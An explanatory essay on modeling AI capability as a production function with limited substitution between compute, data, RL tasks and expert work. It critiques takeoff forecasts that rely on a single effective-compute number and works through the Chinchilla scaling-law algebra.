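# Modeling AI capability as a production function with several inputs and limited substitution

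## What does it mean for AI training inputs to be poor substitutes?

A production function gives the output obtainable from each combination of inputs, such as the harvest from given amounts of land, labor and fertilizer. For an AI model, the inputs are computing power, data, practice tasks and paid expert work, and the output is capability, an index of what the trained model can do. Two inputs are poor substitutes when a developer who runs short of one cannot easily make up for it by buying more of the other. How poor they are matters for forecasts of when AI will automate human work, because the inputs may grow at different rates.

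### How developers train a frontier model

Developers train frontier models, which are among the most capable of their time, in stages. In pretraining, they adjust a neural network's internal numbers, called weights, until the network is good at predicting the next token (a word or a piece of one) in a vast body of text. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026), a technical report from the Chinese electronics company Xiaomi, gives a figure of 30 trillion tokens, mostly text, for the larger of its two models. A shorter stage, midtraining, now usually follows. *Priming Base Models for Agentic Post-Training* (Singhal, Jennings and colleagues, 2026) describes a midtraining recipe from the chip company NVIDIA that adds hundreds of billions of tokens, mainly natural software-engineering records and a small share of transcripts of AI agents at work.

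The next stage is reinforcement learning (RL). The model attempts a task, a grader scores the attempt, and training adjusts the weights to make high-scoring attempts more likely. The setting for this is called an RL environment. In one example from Barber and Denain, who interviewed people across the industry for the research group Epoch AI, the environment is a cloned spreadsheet program. The model has to build a table of revenue by region from raw data, and the grader compares the result with a reference solution. Xiaomi spent $2.6 million on RL for its larger model, whose score on DeepSWE, a software-engineering benchmark, rose from 58.4 to 72.6 during this stage. Generating attempts took 43.8% of the money, updating the weights 43.5%, and grading the remaining 12.7%.

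Every stage uses data and human work. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, the company trained on public web pages, public and private datasets, and synthetic data generated by other models. It also engages workers through data platforms to choose between model outputs and probe the model for failures. Experts write many of the RL tasks. Compute is a poor substitute for suitable tasks. If the model solves a task on every attempt, or on none, the scores are all the same and it learns nothing from them. A developer with plenty of chips and few suitable tasks can run the same tasks again, but Barber and Denain warn that much of the extra compute may be wasted.

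### Two elasticities

Economists describe a production function with two numbers that are easy to confuse. The first, the output elasticity, is the percentage change in output from a 1% change in one input, with the other inputs held fixed. If 1% more data raises the capability index by 0.3%, the output elasticity of data is 0.3.

The elasticity of substitution, written σ (sigma), measures how easily one input can replace another while output stays constant. *Lecture Notes on Elasticity of Substitution* (Bergstrom, 2015) defines it by how a buyer who wants a given output at the lowest cost responds to a change in relative prices. Suppose data becomes 1% more expensive relative to compute. If the buyer raises the ratio of compute to data by 2%, σ is 2, and the inputs are good substitutes. If the buyer raises the ratio by only 0.5%, σ is 0.5, and the inputs are poor substitutes.

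The elasticity of substitution has an advantage over output elasticities for AI, because capability has no natural scale. Output elasticities depend on the scale chosen, so squaring the capability index doubles all of them. The elasticity of substitution does not change, because it depends only on how the inputs trade off along a line of equal output, and squaring the index relabels these lines without moving them. We can therefore ask whether compute and data are poor substitutes even without agreeing on how to score a model.

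### The CES function

The usual way to put σ into a formula is the CES function, short for constant elasticity of substitution. Kenneth Arrow, Hollis Chenery, Bagicha Minhas and Robert Solow explored this class of functions in a 1961 paper. For two inputs X and Z it reads

Y = (a·X^ρ + (1−a)·Z^ρ)^(1/ρ), with σ = 1/(1−ρ).

Y is output, a is a weight between 0 and 1, and ρ (rho) is a number no greater than 1 that sets how well the inputs replace each other. Three special cases have their own names:

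- Perfect substitutes (ρ = 1, σ infinite). The formula becomes a weighted sum, and a unit of X replaces a fixed amount of Z however little Z is left.
- Cobb-Douglas (ρ approaching 0, σ = 1). The formula becomes the product X^a · Z^(1−a), and the output elasticities are constant at a and 1−a.
- Fixed proportions, also called Leontief (ρ approaching minus infinity, σ = 0). Output equals the smaller of the two inputs, and more of the larger one adds nothing.

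Bergstrom points out that every member of the family is a kind of average. With equal weights, perfect substitutes give the arithmetic mean, Cobb-Douglas gives the geometric mean, σ = 0.5 gives the harmonic mean, and fixed proportions give the minimum.

With equal weights and one unit of each input, output is 1 whatever σ is. Suppose X then rises to 100 while Z stays at 1. This represents compute growing a hundredfold while the stock of good tasks stays the same. The table shows the resulting output and how it changes if the developer then doubles either input.

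| Elasticity of substitution | Output at X = 100, Z = 1 | After doubling X | After doubling Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infinite (perfect substitutes) | 50.5 | 100.5 | 51 |
| 1 (Cobb-Douglas) | 10 | 14.1 | 14.1 |
| 0.5 | 1.98 | 1.99 | 3.92 |
| 0 (fixed proportions) | 1 | 1 | 2 |

The same hundredfold increase in X multiplies output by about fifty in the top row and leaves it unchanged in the bottom row. The third row's arithmetic shows why. At σ = 0.5, ρ is −1, so each input enters the formula as its reciprocal, with X contributing 1/100 and Z contributing 1. Doubling Z halves the larger term and almost doubles output, while doubling X barely changes output because its term is already tiny. As σ falls further, ρ grows more negative, the abundant input's term shrinks toward zero, and output comes to depend on the scarce input alone.

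Economists usually call inputs with σ below 1 complements. With σ at 0.5 or 0.8, a developer can still substitute one input for the other, but the amount needed to replace each further unit rises quickly. Only in the extreme case of σ = 0 are the inputs like left and right gloves, useless except in pairs. Whenever σ is below 1, increasing one input alone can raise output only up to a limit, which disappears once σ reaches 1. In the third row, for example, no amount of X will lift output above 2 while Z stays at 1.

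In 2022 Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind fitted the Chinchilla scaling law, which predicts a language model's pretraining error from its size (the number of weights) and the number of tokens it trains on. *A Theory of Training Profit-Optimal LLMs* (2026) calculates that this law implies an elasticity of substitution between size and data of about 0.76. That makes them complements, though far from the fixed-proportions case. With equal weights on the two inputs, σ = 0.76 would give an output of about 4.6 in the example above. The paper nonetheless uses the fixed-proportions formula as an idealization, which simplifies the algebra but makes the inputs less substitutable than the estimate implies.

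With more than two inputs, the plain CES formula applies the same σ to every pair. This implies that pretraining compute can replace RL compute exactly as easily as it replaces the work of a chemist who writes exam questions, which is hard to believe. Modelers avoid this by nesting CES functions. They combine the two kinds of compute in one function with a high σ, then combine the result with expert work in a second function with a low σ. Each nest adds a parameter to estimate.

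### Why cost shares reveal output elasticities

Few outsiders can measure an input's output elasticity directly, for example by giving an AI company 1% more data and seeing what happens to its models. Budget figures are easier to get, and under certain conditions an input's share of total spending (its cost share) equals its output elasticity.

Suppose a developer buys X at price p and Z at price q, and wants to reach a given output as cheaply as possible. At the cheapest mix, the last dollar spent on X must add as much output as the last dollar spent on Z. If it added more, the developer would save money by moving dollars from Z to X. Write μ for the cost of one extra unit of output. Then each price equals μ times the output that one more unit of the input adds:

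p = μ · ∂Y/∂X and q = μ · ∂Y/∂Z.

Multiplying each side by the quantity bought turns prices into spending, so the developer spends pX = μ · X · ∂Y/∂X on the first input, and likewise for the second. Now assume constant returns to scale, meaning that doubling every input doubles output. A theorem of Euler's then says that X · ∂Y/∂X + Z · ∂Y/∂Z = Y, so total spending comes to μY. Dividing the spending on X by the total gives

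cost share of X = (X/Y) · ∂Y/∂X,

and the right-hand side is the output elasticity of X.

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, use this rule to estimate elasticities from AI companies' budgets. They argue that assuming constant returns is harmless when output is an index with no natural unit, because one can rescale the index until they hold. Cost minimization is a more doubtful assumption, because AI companies spend in a hurry on inputs whose value they are still learning. Cunningham and colleagues reply that cost shares are still informative, because they reflect what a company believes an input is worth at the margin. That seems right, but it means the evidence is only as good as the company's judgment.

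A bigger problem for forecasting is that a cost share gives the output elasticity only at today's mix of inputs. Under Cobb-Douglas, the elasticity is the same at every mix. When σ is 0.5, the output elasticity of X in the worked example falls from 0.5 at the starting point, where X and Z are equal, to about 0.01 once X has grown a hundredfold. A forecaster who assumed it would stay at 0.5 would greatly overestimate the effect of adding more X. Forecasting therefore requires σ as well as today's cost shares, and σ can be inferred from how budgets respond to prices. When an input gets cheaper, its share of spending falls if σ is below 1, rises if σ is above 1, and stays the same if σ is exactly 1.

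### Capability and research are separate production functions

Researchers use two different production functions to study AI progress, and confusing the two leads to mistaken arguments. Cunningham and colleagues present them side by side.

The capability function maps training compute T, data D, and algorithmic efficiency A to a trained model. Algorithmic efficiency is the inverse of the training compute needed to reach a fixed capability, so if better methods let a developer reach last year's results with a third of the compute, A triples.

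The research function relates growth in A to human researchers, the AI systems that help them, the compute that runs those systems, and experiment compute, which is used to test ideas rather than for the final training run. Growth also depends on the existing level of A, since past discoveries may make the next ones harder or easier to find.

The production functions for AI capability and for AI research are easy to confuse because both have inputs called compute and labor. A physicist paid to write RL tasks contributes labor to capability, while an engineer who invents a better training method contributes labor to research. Each function has its own elasticities of substitution, so we can learn little about one from an estimate for the other. For example, at a company where no amount of pretraining compute could replace missing RL tasks, good researchers might still replace experiment compute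 rather well by choosing their experiments carefully.

The debate over substitution in AI has mostly been about research. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, model research effort as a CES function of research compute and cognitive labor, then ask what happens when AI systems can do the labor but the stock of chips stays fixed. If σ is above 1, the growing AI workforce can keep raising research effort, and explosive progress in algorithms is possible. If σ is below 1, the fixed compute limits research effort, however large the workforce. Explosive progress would then require each advance to make the next proportional advance easier. Whitfill and Wu find that fairly implausible, because if that were true, human researchers alone could already have caused explosive progress.

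Substitution inside the capability function has received less attention, although the same feedback loop runs through it. Better algorithms make more capable models, which help to find better algorithms. Cunningham and colleagues show that the strength of this loop is the product of two output elasticities: the elasticity of capability with respect to algorithms (A), and the elasticity of algorithmic improvement with respect to capability. If a shortage of data halves the first elasticity, it halves the strength of the loop, even if AI systems help with algorithmic research as much as before.

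Forecasts of automation also depend on the capability function. Many models of AI takeoff, the passage from partial to full automation, multiply A by T to get a single number called effective compute, then use it to estimate the share of tasks that AI can perform. These models omit the other inputs. The omission does little harm if those inputs keep pace with compute or substitute easily for it, but if σ is low and they lag, automation arrives later than these models predict.

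Low σ does not always mean slower progress, though. In the third row of the table, the developer who had been getting almost nothing from extra X nearly doubled output by doubling Z. If tasks or data are the scarce input, and AI systems learn to produce them, compute that had been adding little to output could quickly become productive. Cunningham and colleagues raise this possibility when they note that AI could help design future RL environments.

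How likely any of this is depends on magnitudes that nobody has determined. *The Economics of AI Training Data* (2025) treats it as an open question whether compute and labor can substitute for data at all. Company-level records of training datasets, model performance and revenue would be the best starting point for an answer, but none are public.

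## How do takeoff models use a single effective-compute number?

Because these magnitudes are unknown, forecasters have mostly left out the other inputs and relied on effective compute alone. *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* (Davidson, 2023), written for the grantmaker Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), describes one such model, the Full Takeoff Model. Two later models, Epoch AI's GATE and the AI Futures Model, keep its central idea but change much of the rest.

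### From spending to automated tasks

The chain begins with a budget for the largest training run. Multiplying the dollars by the operations each dollar buys gives training compute T, and multiplying that by algorithmic efficiency A gives effective compute E:

E = A · T = A · (operations per dollar) · (dollars spent).

Davidson measures effective compute, E, in operations run with 2020 algorithms. If better algorithms let a developer in 2025 do with one operation what took ten in 2020, each 2025 operation counts as ten. The model represents every kind of algorithmic progress as a multiplier on compute.

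The three factors multiply, so their growth rates add. In an example from *Takeoff speeds report*, the long version of Davidson's work, spending grows at 30% a year, operations per dollar at 40% and algorithmic efficiency at 40%. Effective compute then grows at 110% a year, compounded continuously, and rises a millionfold in about 13 years.

The model also needs a rule that links E to what AI can do. Davidson first sets the end point as AGI (artificial general intelligence), meaning AI that can perform virtually all cognitive tasks as well as a human professional. Davidson's median guess is that training AGI with 2020 algorithms would take 10^36 operations, about 300 billion times the largest training run as of July 2022. This figure is based on Ajeya Cotra's 2020 "biological anchors" report, which estimated training requirements by analogy with the human brain and other biological systems.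 Davidson raised Cotra's median tenfold because AGI is probably harder to achieve than the target Cotra forecast.

The other fixed point is AI that can perform 20% of cognitive tasks, with each task weighted by what people earned from it in 2020. For the percentages in between, Davidson interpolates, as the forum summary *What a compute centric framework says about AI takeoff* explains. The result is an automation schedule, a curve that assigns a share of tasks to each level of effective compute. The simplest such curve is a straight line on a logarithmic scale:

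share of tasks = 0.2 + 0.8 · log(E/E₂₀) / log(E₁₀₀/E₂₀),

where E₂₀ and E₁₀₀ are the effective compute needed for 20% and 100% of tasks. If E₁₀₀ is 10,000 times E₂₀, a hundredfold increase from the lower point takes AI from 20% to 60% of tasks.

To automate a task, a developer needs AI that can perform it and enough chips to run the copies needed to replace the people who do it now. Davidson tracks these two requirements separately. The main measure of takeoff speed is the time between AI that could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks and AI that could readily automate all of them. "Readily" means organizations could profitably adapt their work to the AI within a year if they made it a priority.

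Finally, AI capability feeds back into its own inputs. AI that can do some research tasks speeds up work on both algorithms and hardware, and AI that can do other tasks raises GDP, which brings in more money for training. Davidson uses a semi-endogenous growth model, in which each further gain takes more research effort than the last. In this model, progress speeds up only if AI adds research effort faster than ideas get harder to find.

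### The effective-compute gap

The ratio E₁₀₀/E₂₀ is the effective-compute gap. Dividing its size by how fast effective compute grows gives a first estimate of takeoff time. Davidson's best guess for the gap is 10,000, but anything from 10 to 100,000,000 seemed plausible to him.

Davidson's simplest calculation assumes that humans do all the research. Effective compute then grows roughly threefold a year, and crossing the gap takes about eight years. A fuller simulation that adds bottlenecks raises this to 12 years, and letting AI help with the research cuts it to five. Davidson then ran the simulation many times with different parameter values and got a median of three years. The median is lower partly because AGI might need less compute than the best guess, which leaves less room for a large gap, and partly because research might be easier to automate than the rest of the economy.

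The size of the gap therefore matters a great deal, but the evidence for it is weak. Davidson combined several rough comparisons, weighting each from 1 to 5.

| Evidence | Suggested gap | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Some tasks take far longer than others to give feedback | More than 100,000 | 2, more if AGI needs a lot of compute |
| Compute needs differ between domains | About 100,000 | 4 |
| Performance rises with compute within one domain | About 100,000 | 3 |
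| Animals with larger brains can do more | About 1,000 | 2 |
| Brain size correlates with IQ in humans | About 100 to 1,000 | 3 |
| Automating only part of a job is awkward | Smaller than otherwise | 4 |

Two further considerations limit the gap but don't provide an estimate of its size. The gap can't be larger than the distance from current systems to AGI (weight 5), and it must start above what current systems can do (weight 3).

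A model of this kind represents differences in data and grading as differences in required compute. Davidson's reasons why some tasks need less compute include more human demonstrations, closer resemblance to the tasks in pretraining, and answers that are easier to check than to produce. Davidson also compares two systems of similar size. AlphaStar, which learned the strategy game StarCraft II largely through RL, took about 2 × 10^23 operations to train, while GPT-1, an early language model, took about 10^19. If some jobs need training like AlphaStar's and others only training like GPT-1's, the gap should be wide.

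The model therefore accounts for a shortage of data by raising the compute requirement, which a developer can always meet by spending more or waiting for better algorithms. This is a strong assumption about substitution, and it is easy to miss because it is built into the estimate of the gap.

### What GATE and the AI Futures Model change

Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025) keeps effective compute and adds a fuller model of the economy. Much of the spending growth in the Full Takeoff Model comes from assumptions about investment, whereas GATE has an idealized planner who decides each period how much to consume and how much to invest in chips, research and other capital. The planner aims to maximize the value of consumption over time, and expanding chip production quickly costs extra. The compute used to train AI systems and the compute used to run them together determine what share of tasks AI can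 do and how much digital labor is available for each task.

*AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model*, published in December 2025 by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, still multiplies algorithmic efficiency by training compute, but it uses trends in what AI systems can do instead of comparisons with the brain. It focuses on AI research, which it divides into coding and "research taste", the skill of choosing directions, picking experiments and learning from the results. Its simulations pass through three stages. The first ends with an Automated Coder, which can replace a leading company's coding staff. The second ends with a Superhuman AI Researcher, which makes human researchers obsolete as well. In the third, AI systems improve themselves toward superintelligence, which takes months in some runs and never happens without more compute in others.

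For coding, the automation schedule is an S-shaped curve. The forecasters set its upper limit slightly above 100%, because a curve that only approached 100% would leave some coding tasks to humans forever. They then choose how much effective compute the Automated Coder requires, and most of the 2026 revisions concern that choice.

### Three anchors for full coding automation

At first the forecasters relied on time horizons. METR, an independent evaluator of AI systems, measures how long software tasks take skilled humans, and an AI's time horizon is the task length at which it succeeds at a given rate. The forecasters extended the trend in time horizons to a length that seemed enough for an Automated Coder. By August 2026 they doubted this method. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) says that nobody knows which time horizon would be enough, or whether any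 finite one would be. Forecasters also disagree strongly about how much faster than exponentially the horizon should grow as effective compute rises.

The benchmark also may not resemble real work. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared time horizons inferred from general benchmark scores with internal figures from OpenAI and Google. At an 80% success rate, the inferred horizons were 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's. An Automated Coder has to do the messy internal work, so a gap that large is a serious problem for this anchor.

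Lifland and colleagues now prefer coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers at AI companies. An uplift of 1 means no help, so they track uplift minus 1 and assume it doubles at a steady rate. Daniel Kokotajlo's median estimates in August were an uplift of 2 at the time, a doubling time of five months, and an uplift of 20 for an Automated Coder. Uplift minus 1 then has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes a little over four doublings, or 21 months, and puts the Automated Coder in spring 2028. In the full model, growth in compute and automated research can change the pace.

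Uplift is closer to what takeoff models are meant to predict, but it is harder to measure. In surveys of Anthropic's employees, reported uplift rose from 1.25 to 4 in seven months. A METR study found only 1.04 to 1.2, though METR thought this was too low because people who expected AI to help were less willing to take part. Kokotajlo's figure of 2 is a judgment between these results.

The third anchor is revenue. The leading developer's annualized revenue has grown tenfold for every 15-point rise in the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one score. The forecasters extrapolate this trend to the revenue they would expect from a company that had just built an Automated Coder. They acknowledge that revenue also depends on profit margins and on how much compute a company devotes to serving customers.

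All three anchors place the Automated Coder on the effective-compute scale without changing which inputs the scale includes. The trends behind them come from years when developers were also buying more data, environments and expert work, so extending the trends implicitly assumes that those purchases will keep pace.

### Complements in research and the economy, but not in training

All three models limit how well some inputs can substitute for others. Davidson combines tasks with a CES function, so the tasks that AI cannot yet do hold back the value of those it can. Physical capital can also be a bottleneck. In the Full Takeoff Model, even unlimited cognitive labor would raise GDP only about fourfold if capital and technology stayed fixed. GATE lets users choose how strongly human and AI inputs complement each other, and it can include a resource in fixed supply, such as land.

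In the AI Futures Model, the main bottleneck is in research. Once AI does the coding, a company can implement experiments faster than it can run them with its scarce compute, so further gains in coding matter less and less. Whitfill and Wu studied the same kind of limit. Eli Lifland suspects that the limit is somewhat too severe in the model, since a company with vast amounts of AI labor could switch to research that needs fewer experiments.

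All of these complements lie outside the function that turns training inputs into capability. That function multiplies algorithmic efficiency (A) by training compute (T), which is the Cobb-Douglas case with an elasticity of substitution of 1. Doubling A always makes up for halving T, and a fixed amount of one never limits how far more of the other can raise capability. The function has no terms for data, environments or expert work.

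If the developer in the earlier example increases its compute a hundredfold while its stock of good tasks stays the same, the straight-line schedule with Davidson's best-guess gap implies that its AI would go from performing 20% of all cognitive tasks to 60%. In the CES calculation with σ at 0.5, the same increase did not quite double output. The two results are not directly comparable because they are on different scales, but the first would be the same whatever the stock of good tasks.

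The forecasters acknowledge this. Davidson listed among the model's limitations that it covers software and compute "but not data/environments". *GATE* includes a similar warning about the availability and quality of data. It also warns against reducing algorithmic progress to a single dimension, since an improvement may be worth more at one scale of training than at another. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) uses invented numbers to show how algorithmic efficiency could depend on the scale at which it is measured, so that no single value describes it. A new design might raise efficiency by a factor of 1.1 in a small training run and by a factor of 4 in one 100,000 times larger.

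In the AI Futures Model, data progress is implicitly proportional to algorithmic progress. Lifland noted this in December 2025 and again in August 2026, adding that data could be more or less of a bottleneck in practice. According to the August update, effective compute also has no meaning until someone chooses a measure of capability, because algorithmic efficiency compares models of equal capability. Partly for this reason, the forecasters switched their website's default display to the ECI, writing that it "seems increasingly fraught" to treat training compute as one number that determines a model's capability. The switch mostly changes the presentation, because they model the ECI as a linear function of the logarithm of effective compute, so a tenfold increase in effective compute always adds the same number of points.

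Brendan Halstead adds a possible bottleneck on the output side. If good coding also depends on an AI's honesty and judgment, and these improve more slowly than its narrow technical skill, the uplift trend could slow even while benchmark scores keep rising.

### The case for one number

Keeping the single number is still reasonable because it needs few parameters. Davidson's automation schedule needs only two points and an interpolation rule. Each additional training input would need a growth rate, a weight and at least one elasticity of substitution, and there is little evidence for estimating them. Guessing all of these values may make the forecast worse, even if the model's structure is more realistic.

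The inputs are also comparatively easy to measure. Outsiders can estimate spending, chip performance and the size of training runs, and they can infer algorithmic efficiency by comparing how much compute older and newer models needed to reach the same score. But they cannot count the environments inside an AI company, let alone judge their quality.

The track record of such forecasts is also fairly encouraging. Davidson's model originally gave a median date for AGI of 2043. According to *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model*, compute and algorithms then improved faster than Davidson had expected, and the same model with updated figures gives medians in the late 2020s or early 2030s. On this reading, the model's structure held up despite the wrong growth rates. According to the same source, much older extrapolations of computing power, such as Ray Kurzweil's and Shane Legg's, also did surprisingly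 well.

This record is weaker evidence than it looks, because if data and environments grew roughly in step with compute, a model without them would fit the past just as well as a model with them. Their predictions would differ only when one input fell behind. The same structure can also produce very different answers. Between December 2025 and April 2026, Kokotajlo's median for the Automated Coder moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, according to the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). In August, Kokotajlo was struck that all three anchors gave nearly the same date, but the parameters for each were Kokotajlo's own choices, and the forecasters admit that they may have favored values that confirmed their existing views.

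### The November 2026 forecast

The group's current forecast is much shorter still. In November 2026 METR estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as it had historically, and guessed that AI caused roughly 80% of the acceleration. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, take this to mean that AI alone had sped up progress 1.7-fold. Less than three months earlier, the chance of a speed-up that large by November was less than 4% under even the most aggressive version of their model.

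All of them now expect a Superhuman AI Researcher to arrive in 2027, assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown. They give a 35–65% chance that AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks will arrive before 2028.

The forecasters made simple extrapolations of research taste, employees' reported productivity and the share of research that Anthropic has automated, which gave dates for the Superhuman AI Researcher between July 2027 and mid-2028. They also kept only those of their existing simulations in which AI was speeding up progress 1.7-fold by November 2026. The median date in these runs was February 2027, or somewhat later if the runs also had to match a smaller speed-up in May. This filtering selects parameter values that agree with the new evidence, but it cannot reveal an input that was missing from every run.

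The missing inputs may matter most in the step from automating AI research to automating other fields. Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, points out that METR's evidence concerns only the automation of AI research. People who expect slower progress often accept that AI research could be automated soon, but argue that expertise in other fields depends on collecting data there. Tadepalli thinks this bottleneck is plausible but isn't sure of it, and notes that the METR report gives those people no reason to change their minds. The AI Futures forecasters described their translation from research ability to general ability as "very rough". In their model, general ability depends on the same effective compute as everything else, so a shortage of, say, medical or legal training data cannot delay it.

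## When can several training inputs be collapsed into one index?

Effective compute is an index, one number that replaces several inputs. Economists have debated for decades when such an index is legitimate, mostly because of capital. A country's capital includes trucks, desks and power stations, and a production function with a single term for capital assumes that they can be added up. *The Measurement of Capital Aggregates* (Brown, 1980) reviews the conditions under which such an index is legitimate. Three of them carry over to AI training: separability, fixed relative prices, and an optimal mix bought from a single budget.

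### Separability

In 1947 Wassily Leontief proved that an index can replace a group of inputs if and only if the trade-offs inside the group do not depend on the inputs outside it. Brown illustrates this property, called separability, with an example. Suppose a firm's ten workers can make 100 units with either three type A machines and one type B, or two type A and three type B. If twenty workers can make 200 units with either set, then the extra labor has not changed how the machines trade off, and the firm can count both sets as the same amount of capital.

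Model size and pretraining data could be grouped into one index, with RL tasks left outside it. Suppose a large model trained on little data and a smaller one trained on more predict text equally well. Separability requires them to stay equally capable after RL, however many tasks the developer has. Robert Solow gave the similar example of generating equipment, which is separable because a factory's output depends only on how much electricity it gets, not on which generators produced it. But if larger models learned more from each RL task, the best trade-off between size and data would shift as tasks accumulated, and no single number could describe the pretrained model.

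Solow thought the condition would seldom hold, even approximately. It holds for brick and wooden buildings, which are nearly the same input, but probably not for bulldozers and trucks. Fisher (1969), in *Approximate Aggregation and the Leontief Conditions*, found that even an approximate index requires Leontief's conditions to hold approximately, unless the production functions behave very irregularly.

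### Fixed relative prices

Inputs can also be collapsed under John Hicks's composite-commodity condition. If the prices of several goods always rise and fall in the same proportion, a buyer can treat them as a single good, measured by total spending divided by their common price level. Diewert (1980), in *Aggregation Problems in the Measurement of Capital*, proves a version for profit-maximizing firms. The result restricts prices but puts no essential restriction on the technology, so the goods can be complements or substitutes.

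Pretraining and RL compute come reasonably close to meeting this condition because developers can run both on much the same chips, so their prices fall together when chips get cheaper. Total spending on chips, adjusted for chip prices, is then a fair index of the two, even if an hour of RL does something different from an hour of pretraining.

Chips and expert work do not have fixed relative prices. In Davidson's example from the Full Takeoff Model, operations per dollar grow at 40% a year, and nobody expects chemists' hourly rates to fall nearly that fast. An index that combined the two would mean something different each year. Diewert shows that small random departures from fixed relative prices do little harm, since they only shift the constant in an estimated production function. A steady drift in one direction is worse because it shifts the function itself.

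Brown also warns that in industries with only a few large firms, a firm's own purchases can change the prices it pays. A developer that hired most of the available specialists in a field, for example, would pay more for each additional hour of their work.

### One budget and the best mix

Leontief's condition has to hold for every combination of inputs, including inefficient ones. According to Brown, Franklin Fisher objected that this is too strict. A production function describes the most that a firm can produce from its inputs, so an index only has to work after the firm has allocated them efficiently.

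Suppose a developer buys every input from one budget at given prices and always chooses the best mix. The budget then determines how much of each input it buys, and those quantities determine capability, so the budget is a valid index. This holds for any elasticity of substitution (σ). For example, left and right gloves can't substitute for each other, but a shopper who always buys them in pairs can describe the purchase with one number, the number of pairs.

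The Chinchilla scaling law gives a worked case. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, modeled a language model's pretraining loss, a measure of how badly it predicts the next token, as

L = E + a/N^α + b/D^β.

N is the number of parameters (weights), and D is the number of training tokens. E here is the irreducible loss, not effective compute. This loss remains because nobody can predict text perfectly. The other letters are coefficients that Hoffmann and colleagues estimated from more than 400 training runs. The developer can influence only the last two terms, which sum to the reducible loss R.

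Training takes about six operations per parameter per token, so training compute T is roughly 6ND. With T fixed, D equals T/(6N), and the reducible loss becomes

R = a/N^α + b·(6N/T)^β.

A larger model shrinks the first term but leaves compute for fewer tokens, which raises the second. Setting the derivative with respect to N to zero gives the best compromise:

α·a/N^α = β·b/D^β.

At this point, 1% more parameters and 1% more tokens would each reduce the loss by the same amount. Combining this condition with T = 6ND gives the best size and the best amount of data for any amount of compute:

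N ∝ T^(β/(α+β)) and D ∝ T^(α/(α+β)).

Putting these back into the formula makes both terms proportional to the same power of T, so that

R = k·T^(−αβ/(α+β)),

where k is a constant. Parameters and tokens have dropped out, and compute alone predicts the loss. If α and β are both 0.35, the exponent is −0.175, and ten times as much compute cuts the reducible loss by a third.

This works even though parameters and tokens are complements. When α = β, raising the reducible loss to the power −1/α turns it into an index that goes up as the model improves:

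R^(−1/α) = (a·N^(−α) + b·D^(−α))^(−1/α).

This is a CES function with ρ = −α, except that its weights do not add up to 1, which only affects the units. Its elasticity of substitution, σ, is therefore 1/(1+α), or about 0.74 when α is 0.35. A balance between model size and data is best only because σ is below 1. If σ were above 1, a developer with fixed compute would do best with an enormous model and hardly any data, or the reverse.

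### Do the coefficients hold up?

Hoffmann and colleagues reported α = 0.34 and β = 0.28. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, reconstructed 240 of the data points from a published chart and got a noticeably different β. They traced the difference to two mistakes in the original work. The fitting program stopped too early, and rounding β from 0.2849 to 0.28 inflated the data term by about 13% for a typical dataset. The original fit also implied about 70 tokens per parameter, whereas Hoffmann and colleagues' other two methods gave about 20, the ratio used to train Chinchilla. The corrected fit also gives about 20.

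When α and β differ, σ is no longer exactly constant, but along the best-mix path it equals 2/(2+α+β).

| Fit | α | β | σ on the best-mix path | Cut in reducible loss from 10 times the compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hoffmann and colleagues, unrounded | 0.339 | 0.285 | 0.76 | 30% |
| Besiroglu and colleagues | 0.348 | 0.366 | 0.74 | 34% |

The first row matches the 0.76 that *A Theory of Training Profit-Optimal LLMs* calculated, and the correction lowers it only slightly. The two exponents in the second row each have a standard error of 0.02, so they could easily be equal. *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023) assumes they are equal for C4, a public collection of web text. For the compute that DeepMind had spent on an earlier model, Gopher, its fit gives an optimum of 70 billion parameters and 1.37 trillion tokens. Chinchilla used almost the same combination, with 70 billion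 parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens.

Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling*, found that the published parameter counts were ambiguous by up to 15.2%, but that this hardly affected the results. When they deliberately distorted the counts by adding or subtracting a constant, as a researcher might by counting some weights and not others, α ranged from 0.20 to 0.48. With β near 0.37, σ would still lie between about 0.70 and 0.78, so the finding that model size and data are complements seems to hold.

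The equality of α and β is less general. *Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2* (Czech, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reports a ratio of β to α of about 0.97 for Meta's Llama 3 text models, but 1.56 for a model of mixed audio and text and 1.91 for another multimodal model. *Economics of Human and AI Collaboration* (2026) derives a production function from a scaling law and applies it to fine-tuning computer-vision models. That function is not CES either, though its inputs are again complements.

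A bigger uncertainty for forecasters is whether the formula holds at much larger scales. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) confirms that it describes the original Chinchilla data well. But when the formula is used to predict large runs from small ones, its errors grow with the gap in compute between them.

### An input that compute cannot buy

The derivation assumed that a developer can always get more tokens by spending more compute on them. Hoffmann and colleagues say in a footnote that they work in the "infinite data regime", where the training run uses fewer tokens than the collection of text contains.

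Suppose instead that only Chinchilla's 1.4 trillion tokens are available and that reusing them does not help. All extra compute then has to go into a larger model. With Besiroglu and colleagues' coefficients, a hundredfold increase in compute would lower the loss only as much as a twentyfold increase with a balanced mix. Even an infinitely large model would only match a balanced one trained with about 60 times Chinchilla's compute, because the data term b/D^β would not shrink. An index based on compute alone would not reflect this limit.

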